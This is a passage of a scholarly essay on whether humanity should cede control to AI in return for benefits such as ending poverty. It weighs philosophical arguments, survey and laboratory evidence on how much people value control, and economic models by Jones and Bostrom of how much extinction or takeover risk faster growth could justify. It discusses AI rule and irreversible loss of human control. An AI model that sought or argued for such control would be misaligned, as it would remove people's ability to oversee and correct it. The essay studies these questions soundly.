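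The remaining option is to limit risk, for example by forbidding any step with more than a 1% chance of ending self-government. Huemer objects that permitted steps can add up to a forbidden one. Suppose 100 ministries each adopt an AI system with an independent 0.9% chance of ending self-government. Every ministry stays within the limit, yet the chance that at least one system ends self-government is about 60%. The limit would have to apply to the ministries' combined risk, and someone would have to decide which steps to group together.

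Another reply is to forbid only the *intentional* destruction of self-government and to treat unintended losses as side effects that benefits can justify. Huemer discusses this reply for cases such as bombing a military target near civilians. Oddly, this prohibition would not cover gradual disempowerment by AI, because nobody intends it.

Smith's own solution has two parts, both based on ideas he credits to Chad Lee-Stronach. He first gives each outcome separate scores for the higher and the lower value, so that the doctor can compare the risks of death and choose the smallest. Used alone, this would still let a one-in-100-million difference in the risk to liberty outweigh a billion people escaping poverty. So he also lets decision-makers ignore *de minimis* risks, which are too small to matter. To keep small risks from adding up as they do in the ministries, he suggests judging them by how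 abnormal the outcome would be rather than how probable.

On that approach, people might ignore the chance that a freak series of hardware faults locks everyone out of a welfare system, but they could not ignore a slow loss of the skills needed to run payments without AI. Even if they thought that loss improbable, it could happen without anything abnormal, as officials retire and offices close. Treating the two risks differently in this way seems right. But strict priority, in its most workable form, then requires a judgement about what normally happens to societies that depend on very capable AI, and there are no such societies to observe yet.

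### Rights that give way

On a less strict view, rights hold in ordinary circumstances but yield in extreme ones. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls a prohibition that works this way a *threshold constraint*, because it forbids a type of act only up to a threshold. The right to self-government might hold against a gain for ten thousand people, or even ten million, but yield if enough was at stake. Some people would say that a billion people escaping extreme poverty is easily enough, while others would set the threshold at the survival of humanity.

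People who hold this view can also count only some gains towards the threshold. Smith notes that many philosophers think no number of mild headaches could outweigh one innocent person's life. Someone who agrees might count preventing hunger and early death, but not slightly raising the incomes of people who are already comfortable, even billions of them. The 20% annual growth in Amodei's "dream scenario" would then support ceding control only to the extent that it reached people in serious need.

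The usual objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's worry that thresholds are "alien additions" to theories of this kind, made to avoid counterexamples. If the threshold were 900 million people, ceding control would be wrong if it freed 899,999,999 people from poverty but permissible if it freed one more. It is hard to see why one more person would make ceding control permissible when the first 899,999,999 apparently did nothing to change whether it was wrong.

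Supporters can reply that the threshold is vague, just as some people are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. They therefore do not have to give an exact figure, but this reply does not explain why gains that once counted for nothing should start to count.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* replies differently to a similar complaint, about how much of some capacity a being must have before it matters morally. It rejects the appeal to vagueness and argues that crossing a threshold brings a moderate change, not a radical one. The same idea works for self-government. Each poor person's interests count, however few poor people there are, and the right to self-government always counts against them. Ceding control is therefore slightly wrong at 899,999,999 people and just permissible at 900 million.

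This makes the threshold much less arbitrary, but also less distinctive. If the gains count all along and eventually outweigh the right, the threshold is close to being a break-even value. The remaining difference is that trivial gains are not added together.

### When neither option is better

Perhaps the two outcomes cannot be ranked. Values are *incommensurable* if people cannot measure them on a common scale. The philosopher Joseph Raz used a stronger test, calling two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses his example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist.

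The second half of the test needs an argument, since two options that seem evenly matched might simply be equal. Let *Keep* be the world in which people govern themselves and a billion stay poor, and *Cede* the one in which a billion escape poverty and self-government ends. The small-improvement argument then goes as follows:

1. Neither Keep nor Cede is better than the other.
2. *Cede-plus*, in which one more village escapes poverty, is better than Cede.
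3. Cede-plus is not better than Keep.
4. If Keep and Cede were equally good, anything better than Cede would also be better than Keep. Cede-plus is better than Cede but not better than Keep, so Keep and Cede are not equally good.

When two weights balance exactly, an extra gram on one side tips the scale. Here the extra village does not decide the choice, so the two outcomes were not equally good to begin with. If the argument works, control has no exact break-even value in this case, meaning no amount of benefit that would make ceding it exactly as good as keeping it.

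Someone who is sure that one outcome is better will reject the first step. Others doubt the third. People may hesitate because they know too little about life under AI rule, and more information would then reveal a ranking. Or "better" may be vague, as the philosopher John Broome argues. In that case, Keep is better than Cede, worse than it or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. The argument cannot rule this out, because hesitation looks much the same whatever its cause.

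Two outcomes that are hard to compare overall can still be compared in particular respects. Cede is plainly better for income, and Keep for political freedom. Some exchanges are also easy to judge overall. For example, hardly anyone would end self-government everywhere to lift one family out of poverty.

In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that besides being better, worse or equal, two things can be *on a par*. Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and their work is too different for them to be equally creative, but she thinks people can still compare them. Her argument uses a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone hopeless. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair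 incomparable, so Mozart remains comparable with each sculptor up the line, including Michelangelo.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Ending self-government to help one family is clearly worse than keeping it. The number of families helped can then grow by one at a time until a billion people have escaped poverty. If adding one family never makes the options incomparable, Keep and Cede are still comparable at the end. If neither is better and they are not equal, they are on a par. Philosophers have challenged the claim about small changes, which resembles the bad argument that removing one hair never makes anyone bald. Still, parity reasonably describes a choice in which people can say a good deal about both options but not which is better.

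Raz had another reason for resisting a common scale. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought part of being a companion was refusing to treat companionship as equal in value to any sum of money. Citizens might feel the same about a price for their vote. But Raz did not say companionship was worth more than money, because then everyone who chose money would be acting against reason. A father who works abroad for two years to pay for his children's schooling has left his wife for money, but few people would say he did not value her. Refusing even to consider a price is easier for people who already have enough money.

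### How to choose anyway

People can act rationally without an exact value for *a*. Suppose someone thinks ceding control is clearly worthwhile when the break-even value is above 20 and clearly not worthwhile when it is below 5, and cannot rank the options in between. With the earlier figures for the benefits and for the loss if things go wrong, the chance of failure decides which situation they are in:

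| Chance of failure, *p* | Break-even value | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | Ceding control is better |
| 5% | 10 | Neither is better |
| 10% | −10 | Keeping control is better |

Better evidence about *p* can therefore settle the choice even if the philosophical question stays open.

In the middle row, the economist Amartya Sen's account of rational choice allows either option. He distinguishes *optimising*, which requires an option at least as good as every other, from *maximising*, which requires only that no other option is better. On this account, people may cede control, but they are not irrational if they refuse. Chang adds that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one and thereby create a reason to stick with it. For example, someone who chooses the clarinet over law and works at it for years has reasons to keep playing that the lawyer lacks.

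This freedom can lead to a worse outcome when people choose more than once. Suppose humanity refuses to cede control when that would free a billion people from poverty. Ten years later it accepts a worse offer, which frees 900 million. Each decision may be permissible by itself, but together they free 100 million fewer people than the first offer would have. Broome answers that people may change their minds as long as they disown the earlier decision, and that endorsing both at once is the puzzling thing. Humanity could not change its mind again after ceding control. A government that turned down a good offer on principle should be able to say what has changed before it takes a poorer one.

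### When poverty is itself a lack of control

In *Development as Freedom*, Sen (1999) rejects the division between material welfare and freedom used in the case so far. Under his *capability approach*, he judges how well off people are by what they are actually able to do and be. Poverty is then a lack of basic capabilities, such as being able to stay healthy or get an education, and low income is one cause of it. A mother who cannot refuse dangerous work or take a sick child to a doctor has little control over her life, whatever rights her country's constitution gives her.

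Sen also thinks freedom matters in itself, as well as for what it produces. In a passage in the Ikeda Center's *Global Citizenship*, he calls it "the ultimate end of development" and also an effective means to it, since different freedoms tend to support one another. So he does not simply side with the cash transfer. *Development as Freedom* lists "poverty as well as tyranny" among the sources of unfreedom that development has to remove, and giving up control over AI to end poverty might create something like tyranny.

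Looked at this way, much of the exchange is between freedoms, and what each person gives up depends on where they start:

| Person | Freedom in daily life | Political freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, in a democracy | Large gain | Loses a share in self-government |
| Poor, under a dictatorship | Large gain | Loses the hope of self-government |
| Comfortable, in a democracy | Little change | Loses a share in self-government |

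A poor voter who gives up political freedom to escape poverty gains another freedom in return, but a comfortable voter gives it up so that someone else can gain a freedom, so the two cases need different arguments. The poor voter might reasonably decide that being able to feed her children gives her more control over her life than her vote does. She cannot decide that for the comfortable voter, who would lose political freedom and get almost nothing back. But if he refuses the exchange, he protects his own freedom partly by denying her the freedom she would gain.

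Rawls would treat this differently. He lets one basic liberty limit another, but he does not count freedom from poverty as a basic liberty and deals with poverty through the separate condition about basic needs. Sen counts both basic liberties and freedom from poverty as freedoms, which makes it easier to consider trading one for the other but does not settle whether the trade is justified.

Calling everything freedom can also hide important differences. Des Gasper, a development scholar, and his co-author argue that Sen stretches the word too far, and that he should keep freedom's parts distinct and recognise other values besides it. Their example is women's work as caregivers, but the warning also applies to AI. Someone defending AI rule could add up a billion people's new choices about food and schooling and claim that total freedom had risen, without mentioning that nobody could vote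 any more. Reporting the two kinds of freedom separately avoids this.

### Counting control twice, or not at all

Sen's distinction between freedom as an end and as a means also helps prevent double counting. The protection that control gives people, as a means, is already reflected in *p* and in *L*, the loss if things go wrong, so only control's value as an end belongs in *a*.

The error is to count the protection that control provides twice, once in *a* and once in the expected loss. In the first numerical example, the break-even value was 10 after subtracting an expected loss of 15. Suppose a citizen sets *a* at 12 and decides to keep control. Of that 12, she assigns 4 to self-government itself and 8 to the danger that the system will stop paying people and nobody will be able to correct it. The 15 already includes that danger, so she should set *a* at 4. Since 4 is less than 10, by her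 own values she should cede control.

A simple way to check how much control is worth in itself is to ask how much it would still be worth under the benevolent AI described earlier. Taylor criticizes Rawls for a related mistake. Showing how much people need a liberty to protect their other interests does not show how much that liberty is worth in itself.

People can make the same mistake in favour of ceding control. If the benefit, *B*, already includes the freedom that a poor family gains from a higher income, lowering *a* because the family has become freer counts that freedom twice.

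Leaving *a* out is probably the more common error. An economist can put figures on cash payments, hospital visits and tonnes of carbon, but nobody buys and sells collective self-government, so it has no market price. Omitting it has the same effect on the sum as setting it to zero, though it looks more cautious than choosing a figure that could be disputed. Without *a*, ceding control comes out ahead by 10 in the example, and anyone who relies on that result is implicitly assuming that people would give up governing themselves for any gain at all.

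Even someone who thinks control and income have no common measure should object to setting *a* to zero. If they cannot rank the options while the break-even value is between 5 and 20, no single number for *a* is right, but zero is certainly wrong. Researchers can survey people about what they would accept, or use existing methods for weighting things that have no price. If neither gives a usable number, an economist can still report that ceding control comes out ahead by 10 before counting the loss of self-government, and ask the people who would lose it whether 10 is enough.

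## What do people accept in exchange for control?

Most people will give up some money to keep control, though many would also trade some control away for enough money. Researchers have measured these trade-offs in laboratory games played for a few euros and in surveys about living without elections. They have also asked people which decisions they would hand to AI. The results suggest that *a*, the intrinsic value of control, is above zero for most people, but they don't show how large *a* would be when ceding control to AI.

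### Paying to decide

People often want to decide for themselves because they expect to decide better than anyone else would, but they may also value deciding for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) used a game followed by a pricing task to separate these two reasons. Most of the subjects were students in Zurich.

In the game, a player called the principal starts with the right to run a project that pays both her and another player, the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions, and usually one favours the principal and the other favours the agent. That player also chooses an effort level between 0 and 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds, and higher effort costs more.

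The principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent run the project, without knowing how much effort the agent has chosen. The agent takes over if the chosen effort meets that minimum. Her minimum is therefore the effort at which deciding herself and delegating are equally good for her, regardless of how hard she expects the agent to work.

Suppose she would choose an effort of 50 herself and would hand over at 40. In one version of the game, her choices amount to two gambles:

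| Who decides | Chance of success | Her points if it succeeds | Her points if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | 50% | 195 | 75 |
| The agent, at the lowest effort she accepts | 40% | 190 | 100 |

She has just indicated that she likes these two situations equally. Later she sees both gambles again, among 20 in random order, with no mention of the game. For each one, she states the smallest sure payment she would take instead. If she cared only about the payoffs, she would name the same amount for both. If she names 140 for the first and 160 for the second, deciding for herself was worth 20 points to her.

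On average, the 69 principals priced the gambles from delegating 16.7% higher than the gambles from deciding themselves. About 83% of them put a positive value on control. The value was positive in all ten versions of the game, and it roughly doubled when Bartling and colleagues doubled the payoffs. However, the difference between the two kinds of gamble was only 7.1% when measured by their average payoffs instead of the principals' own prices.

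Subjects valued control more when the agent's interests were close to their own. Bartling and colleagues had expected the opposite, because some political scientists hold that power matters only when interests conflict. If the finding also applies to AI, people would still have a reason to keep control of a system whose goals exactly matched their own.

In the earlier example, where keeping control was worth 70, a premium of 16.7% would mean that ceding control had to be worth about 82, and the highest acceptable chance of failure would fall from 7.5% to about 4.6%. But the largest payoff in the game was 560 points, or about 34 Swiss francs. The value of control doubled between two small stakes, which is weak evidence that it would keep growing in proportion for stakes as large as a country's income.

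### Would people pay to keep control from a machine?

The agent in the Zurich experiment was another student. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in France and Japan and varied who would take over: another person, a simple computer program playing alone, or the program making decisions on behalf of a person who had no say.

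Comparing the versions separates three motives for wanting control. Independence is the wish not to be affected by another person's decision, power is the wish to affect someone else, and self-reliance is the wish to carry out one's own decision. When the program plays alone, there is no other person to be independent of or have power over, so whatever people still pay for control must come from self-reliance.

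| Motive | How the researchers measured it | France, points | Japan, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Value of control when the program plays alone | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power | Extra value when the program decides for a passive person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence | Extra value when another person decides | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Among the 274 principals in the analysis, self-reliance was the only motive that clearly added to the value of control. It was worth about €0.91 per game in France and 123 yen in Japan. The negative figures for power and independence in Japan are only weak evidence that people there dislike either.

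In the dispute about benevolent AI, Pettit's complaint is that people would be subject to another's power, but the participants paid nothing extra to avoid being subject to another person. They behaved more like people who share Nozick's worry about machines that live our lives for us, even with a program that picked its effort at random. This finding may not hold in other settings. Ferreira and colleagues report that Neri and Rommeswinkel found, in a different experiment, that independence did matter.

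If self-reliance is the motive, the laboratory premium is weak evidence of how much people value collective self-government, because one voter among millions almost never gets to carry out their own decision. Someone who valued control only for that reason would lose a lot by giving up control over their own work or home, but hardly anything by giving up control over their country's laws. To learn how much people value self-government, researchers have to ask about politics.

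### The price of free elections

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each person saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both. The societies varied at random in the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, public health insurance, whether elections were free, and whether effort or connections helped people get ahead.

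Because the features varied at random, the researchers could measure how much each one improved a society's rating. Dividing the effect of elections by the effect of income gives the rise in personal income that would make up for losing elections. This was 168% of the national average income in Brazil, 236% in France and 219% in the United States. Adserà and colleagues summarise this as people's income having to at least triple. For someone on an average income, that is right for France and the United States, but in Brazil income would have to reach about 2.7 times its starting level.

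The incomes in the survey ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, and the researchers reached the figure of a tripled income by extending a straight line far beyond that range. This method is accurate only if each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. In a later study by the same team, raising a person's income from 2 to 2.5 times the average hardly improved a society's rating. The income people would require in exchange for control may therefore be much higher than the straight line implies, and for some people no income may be enough.

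AI would offer more than income, however. Adserà and colleagues used their results to predict that about 75% of people would prefer a society with elections to an otherwise identical one without them. Higher incomes alone would turn a majority against elections only if they rose by about 400% in Brazil and France and 500% in the United States. In France, better institutions could have the same effect without such a large rise in income. If only the society without elections had public health insurance, support for the democratic one would fall to slightly above half. If the society without elections also rewarded effort over connections, a slight majority would prefer it. Most Americans would prefer it only if it were also more equal and had incomes four times as high.

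A government run by AI that brought good health care and fair treatment might appeal to many people who would not give up control for money alone. But France already has public health insurance and free elections, so people there would not gain public health insurance by ceding control.

### Eight countries, eight prices

For *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026) ran a similar survey in a much wider range of societies, covering eight countries in the spring of 2025. They surveyed about 2,000 people in most countries, 1,200 in Argentina and 800 in Singapore, and included only city residents in China and India. Respondents judged eight pairs of societies, which had a wider range of incomes than in the earlier study and now also differed in how often people were afraid to walk alone at night.

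The American figures show how the calculation works. Free elections raised the chance that an American chose a society by 26.2 percentage points. An increase in personal income equal to the national average raised it by 21.0 points. Dividing 26.2 by 21.0 gives 1.25, so the price of elections is 125% of the average income. (The paper's abstract puts it at twice the average income, which doesn't match these results.)

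The table gives this price for each country, calculated from all eight choices and then from each person's first choice alone. For comparison, it gives the price of safety, calculated for 25 more days in every 100 when people are not afraid to walk alone at night. All prices are percentages of national average income.

| Country | Elections, all choices | Elections, first choice only | Safety, all choices |
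|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 196 | 237 | 50 |
| United States | 125 | 216 | 68 |
| Mexico | 104 | 254 | 51 |
| South Africa | 96 | 154 | 40 |
| Philippines | 78 | 302 | 43 |
| India | 58 | 145 | 63 |
| Singapore | 43 | 114 | 73 |
| China | 26 | 52 | 45 |

When all choices are included, Argentinian respondents valued elections more than seven times as highly as Chinese respondents did. Countries differed less on safety, where the highest valuation was less than twice the lowest. The weight people gave to income also varied by a factor of only about two. In Argentina and the United States, the best predictor of people's choices was whether a society had elections. In Mexico, South Africa, the Philippines, India and China it was personal income, and in Singapore it was safety.

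The price for elections is higher in every country when only the first of the eight choices is counted, and in the Philippines it is nearly four times as high. The first-choice estimates use an eighth of the data and are imprecise, especially the Philippine one. But people in every country gave income less weight in their first choice than over all eight. Perhaps they started comparing the numbers more closely once they had seen a few pairs.

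Which choices the estimate uses can reverse the answer. In Amodei's most hopeful scenario for sub-Saharan Africa, handing economic policy to AI would, on the earlier figures, raise average income after ten years by at most about 138%. In South Africa, the study's only sub-Saharan country, that gain would be enough to make up for losing elections if the estimate uses all eight choices, but not if it uses first choices alone. A government could therefore cite public opinion for or against the handover, depending on which estimate it picked.

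The American price was 219% in the 2023 study and 125% in this one. The drop doesn't show that Americans came to care less about elections, because the later study offered different incomes, added safety as a feature and used a different survey panel. The 2023 figures also come from ratings, while those in the table come from choices.

### Why poorer people ask for less

People may value elections and still give them up for a relatively small gain in income. Adserà and colleagues compared choices in which the respondent's own imaginary income was below or above average. When it was below average, a gain of 20–50% of the national average was usually enough to make up for losing elections (about 75% in Argentina), compared with 50–100% when it was above average. Yet having elections changed people's choices by about the same amount in both cases. A smaller gain was enough at low incomes because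 extra money matters more to people who have little.

Nisbet and Mortenson found that support for democratic principles in the United States falls when people face economic hardship. Poor people might therefore accept an offer both because they need the money more and because hardship has weakened their attachment to democracy.

Either reason makes it harder to use these prices to set *a*. Adding up what each person would accept would give a poor person's say in government less value simply because that person is poor. The price could also rise after the exchange. If a poor country ceded control to AI and became rich, its citizens might then value self-government more than the income they had gained, when they could no longer regain control.

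### What people would hand to AI

People can believe that AI would make better decisions and still not want it to decide for them. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys the public about AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. It reports that 36.6% agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide.

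The organisation has elsewhere reported that 58% of people think AI could decide better. Its report of the 36.6% figure doesn't include the exact question, so the gap could come from different wording, different respondents or a change in opinion. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes with a description of who answered. The 3.7% matters more than either figure for the question of ceding control, because it concerns what people want and not only how well they think AI would do.

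Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% of respondents said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said that it should never set a criminal sentence. The question is similar to the earlier thought experiment about a benevolent AI, and the answers suggest that most respondents object to AI rule for reasons besides its mistakes. But an accurate AI could still be unkind, so some of them may still have feared abuse. About a third did not rule out letting AI decide the rules.

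Other answers suggest that people object to losing their say to anyone, human or machine. Only 8.4% wanted another human to make community decisions for them. Many also felt they had little influence to lose, and 45.8% said their opinion counts "a little" or "not at all" in the setting that matters most to them. People who already feel ignored might place little value on self-government now but would value it much more if it worked.

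The survey reached only people with reliable internet access, and 67% of respondents were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that the results don't represent any country's population. The survey also had no question about whether people would accept AI rule in exchange for a specific benefit, such as doubling their income or ending hunger in their region.

### Chores, therapy and the right to step in

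People are willing to give up some control over everyday tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The tasks came from nine areas of life and included booking travel, managing money and coping with distress. On a scale from 0 for none to 4 for the whole task, travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. People wanted AI to do the whole task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%.

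The median respondent would pay $10 once, or $5 a month, for an automated version of a task, whereas people in the laboratory paid to keep a decision. Both results could hold if people value control over some decisions and find it a burden over others. Few people would feel less free because a machine had rebooked their flight. The average value people place on control across all decisions would therefore be a poor guide to how much they value the decisions they would lose by ceding control to AI.

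Trust in the AI system was the factor most strongly linked to wanting it to do more. When trust was one point higher on a five-point scale, the share of the task people wanted to hand over was about half a point higher. Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling lowered it by less than a tenth of a point. Trust is mostly a belief about results, so these answers reflect the instrumental value of control much more than its intrinsic value. If AI became more trustworthy, people would probably hand over more.

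Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", which is close to bounded delegation. One participant wanted a system to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". In the written answers, however, only 8.8% explicitly asked to keep a power such as reviewing, approving or overriding what the system did. About 48% asked the AI to do the task itself, 66% asked it to help or work alongside them, and many asked for both. Perhaps most people assumed they could step in, in which case they might not notice if they gradually lost that power.

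### What these prices leave out

Even the most careful of these studies measures what people accept in exchange for something other than control over AI. Some of the differences make its figures too high as estimates of *a*, and others make them too low.

The prices people put on elections are probably too high for the AI case in one respect, because they concern human rulers. People who imagine a country without elections may think of dictators, secret police and stolen money. Adserà and colleagues argue that their figures mainly capture elections' intrinsic value, since each society's income, health insurance and inequality appear separately. But they accept that respondents may also value elections as a way to protect good outcomes in the future. Anyone who entered the full 125% as *a* would therefore count that protection twice.

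In another respect, the prices are too low to apply to ceding control to AI, because people could reverse most of the choices. A principal in Zurich who lost one decision had another in the next round, and someone who dislikes an AI travel agent can go back to booking flights. The surveys on elections described societies without specifying whether elections could return. Ceding control to AI would be permanent in practice and might affect all of humanity, so people should want more in return than they would for giving up elections in one country.

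It is also unclear how well these results predict what people would accept in practice. The laboratory subjects played for small amounts of real money. The survey respondents considered larger gains and losses, such as a higher income or the loss of their vote, but these were hypothetical. Someone who chooses a richer society without elections in a survey might still join a protest if a government tried to abolish elections.

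People's preferences also adapt to the lives they lead. In the eight-country study, country of residence accounted for over half of the explained differences in how much people valued elections, compared with less than a third for income and safety. City residents in China, who have never chosen their national government in free elections, asked for the least in exchange for living without them. They may have learned to live without elections or may expect less from them, and some may have answered cautiously. Adserà and colleagues say their study cannot identify the cause.

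If people value control because they have exercised it, they would accept less in exchange for it after it had been given up. A survey taken forty years into AI rule might find that citizens wanted almost nothing in exchange for a power they had never used. Their contentment could not show that their grandparents had made a good bargain. It would also leave open whether preferences can settle what is right and whether a majority may impose the exchange on people who refuse it.

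A similar survey could estimate *a* more closely by describing two societies governed by equally kind and competent AI systems, only one of which lets citizens overrule the system. Since nothing would go wrong in either society, the income people would give up to live in the one with human control would mostly reflect the intrinsic value of control. Researchers could then tell some respondents that the arrangement was permanent and others that it would last ten years, and measure how much more income people would give up to keep control when the arrangement was permanent.

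## How much risk do economic models say large gains can justify?

Economists have calculated how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. Their answers range from zero to well over 90%, depending mostly on how much people who are already rich benefit from extra money and whether AI would also let people live longer. The models deal with AI that might kill everyone, but with a little extra arithmetic they also apply to AI that takes control and leaves people alive.

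### When to switch the AI off

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* per year but has a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. Society runs it for *T* years and then switches it off. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption forever. For simplicity, the model treats the growth and risk from all *T* years as arriving at once, so society chooses only *T*.

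Consumption grows from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance of surviving is e^(−*δT*). If *u*(*c*) is the welfare a person gets in a year from consuming *c*, and death counts as zero, society should choose *T* to maximise

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*)

Running the AI a little longer puts all of that welfare at risk, which costs *δu*(*c*). It also raises consumption, which adds *gcu*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the cost has risen to match the gain:

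*u*(*c*) / (*cu*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American. He starts from estimates that value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and divides by average annual consumption of about $40,000.

Suppose *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%. Running the AI for another year then brings an expected loss of 1% of 6 years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and a gain of 10%, so society should keep going. But people have more to lose as they get richer. Jones first assumes "log utility", under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(*c*/*c*₀). The expected loss matches the gain when this value reaches 10. At that point ln(*c*/*c*₀) is 4, so consumption has grown about 55-fold, which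 takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

The result depends heavily on *δ*. If *δ* is 2%, the first year costs 12% of consumption and adds only 10%, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and nobody has better ones.

### Why more money stops helping

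Assuming log utility also gives growth a high value. Economists use *γ* to measure how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and log utility is the case where *γ* is 1. When *γ* is 2, Jones's formula for a year's welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A year of life is then worth 6 to the average American today, 6.5 to someone who consumes twice as much, and 6.9 to someone who consumes ten times as much. Its value can never reach 7, so even unlimited consumption would make a year of life at most a sixth better than the average American's is today.

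At a 1% yearly risk, that cuts the time society should run the AI from 40 years to four and a half. Consumption would rise by 57%, with a 4% chance of extinction. When *γ* is 3, society should stop after about two and a half years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

Jones's second model is closer to a decision to cede control, because society either adopts the AI for good or never does, and faces the whole risk once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. Jones adds up everybody's future welfare, giving less weight to later years, and finds the largest risk of extinction at which adopting the AI is still worthwhile:

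| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, and half as many people die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, where *γ* is 2, the future is worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth in Jones's formula. Society breaks even when the chance of surviving, multiplied by 341.7, equals 325, which gives a risk of 4.9%. Even infinite consumption raises the value of the future only to 350, because welfare is already close to its ceiling.

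Halving the death rate raises the value to 458. A longer life adds whole years, each worth between 6 and 7, and there is no limit to how many years a person can enjoy. Extinction takes away years of life, so Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units". Someone who expects to live 200 years instead of 100 if all goes well has much more reason to accept the risk of extinction.

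Giving more weight to the distant future widens the split further. With infinite consumption and no change in death rates, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% when *γ* is 2 and 0.9% when it is 3, because a much larger future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in both cases.

The high figures depend on the assumption that people can get longer lives only by adopting the dangerous AI. But people could get many of the same medicines from AI that they still controlled. Suppose AI under human control would also halve the death rate, and ceding control would only raise growth from 2% to 10%. Jones did not consider this case, but his formula can be applied to it. When *γ* is 2, keeping control is worth 438 and ceding it is worth 458, so the acceptable risk of extinction falls from 29% to 4.3%. When *γ* is 3, the acceptable risk falls from 26.5% to 1.6%.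 Most of the risk that seemed acceptable was therefore justified by counting the medicines as a benefit of ceding control.

### A risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts years of life instead of income and considers only people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, because everyone alive today will die if nothing changes.

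His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which implies an average of some 1,400 more years. With a chance *x* that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

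that is, if *x* is below about 97%. The figure depends on the 1,400 years. If AI gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%. Jones's results are not so different once the two models offer similar gains. In both, without discounting, doubling people's lives would justify a risk of up to 50%.

Bostrom then adds considerations that the simple model leaves out. People may care less about years in the far future, and his formulas imply that discounting future years by 3% a year lowers the limit from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 72%. People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth. Bostrom accounts for this with a curve based on health research, which lowers the limit to about 61%.

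These limits assume that the only choice is to launch now or never. Bostrom's timing models add the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Without discounting, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best wait of 9.4 years. By then the risk would be about 19%. Another year would lower it by roughly two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year and lose a four-in-five chance of a very long life. That loss would cancel out the gain in safety, so waiting longer wouldn't help.

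Slow progress on safety can justify either a long wait or no wait at all. If there is no progress and no discounting, people should launch at once even at a 95% risk, because waiting gains them nothing. With 3% discounting and still no progress, they should never launch if the risk is 50% or more.

Bostrom thinks safety work would go fastest once developers had a finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, it therefore makes sense to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He also considers cases where people test the system during the pause. The best plan is then to launch soon if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, but this works only if whoever is in charge will accept a failed test.

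Bostrom found that much longer waits could be worthwhile if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, because most people alive today could then wait decades for it to become safe. He says such a breakthrough might come from less advanced AI, or from specialised uses that don't require full deployment. Bounded delegation could provide both of these routes to slower ageing.

### Whose lives, and whose preferences?

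Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future, so his decision to leave them out surprised some readers. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's focus on people alive today "single-minded". Bostrom says he is leaving future generations for later work. Häggström replies that a philosopher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if politicians might use it to justify a launch.

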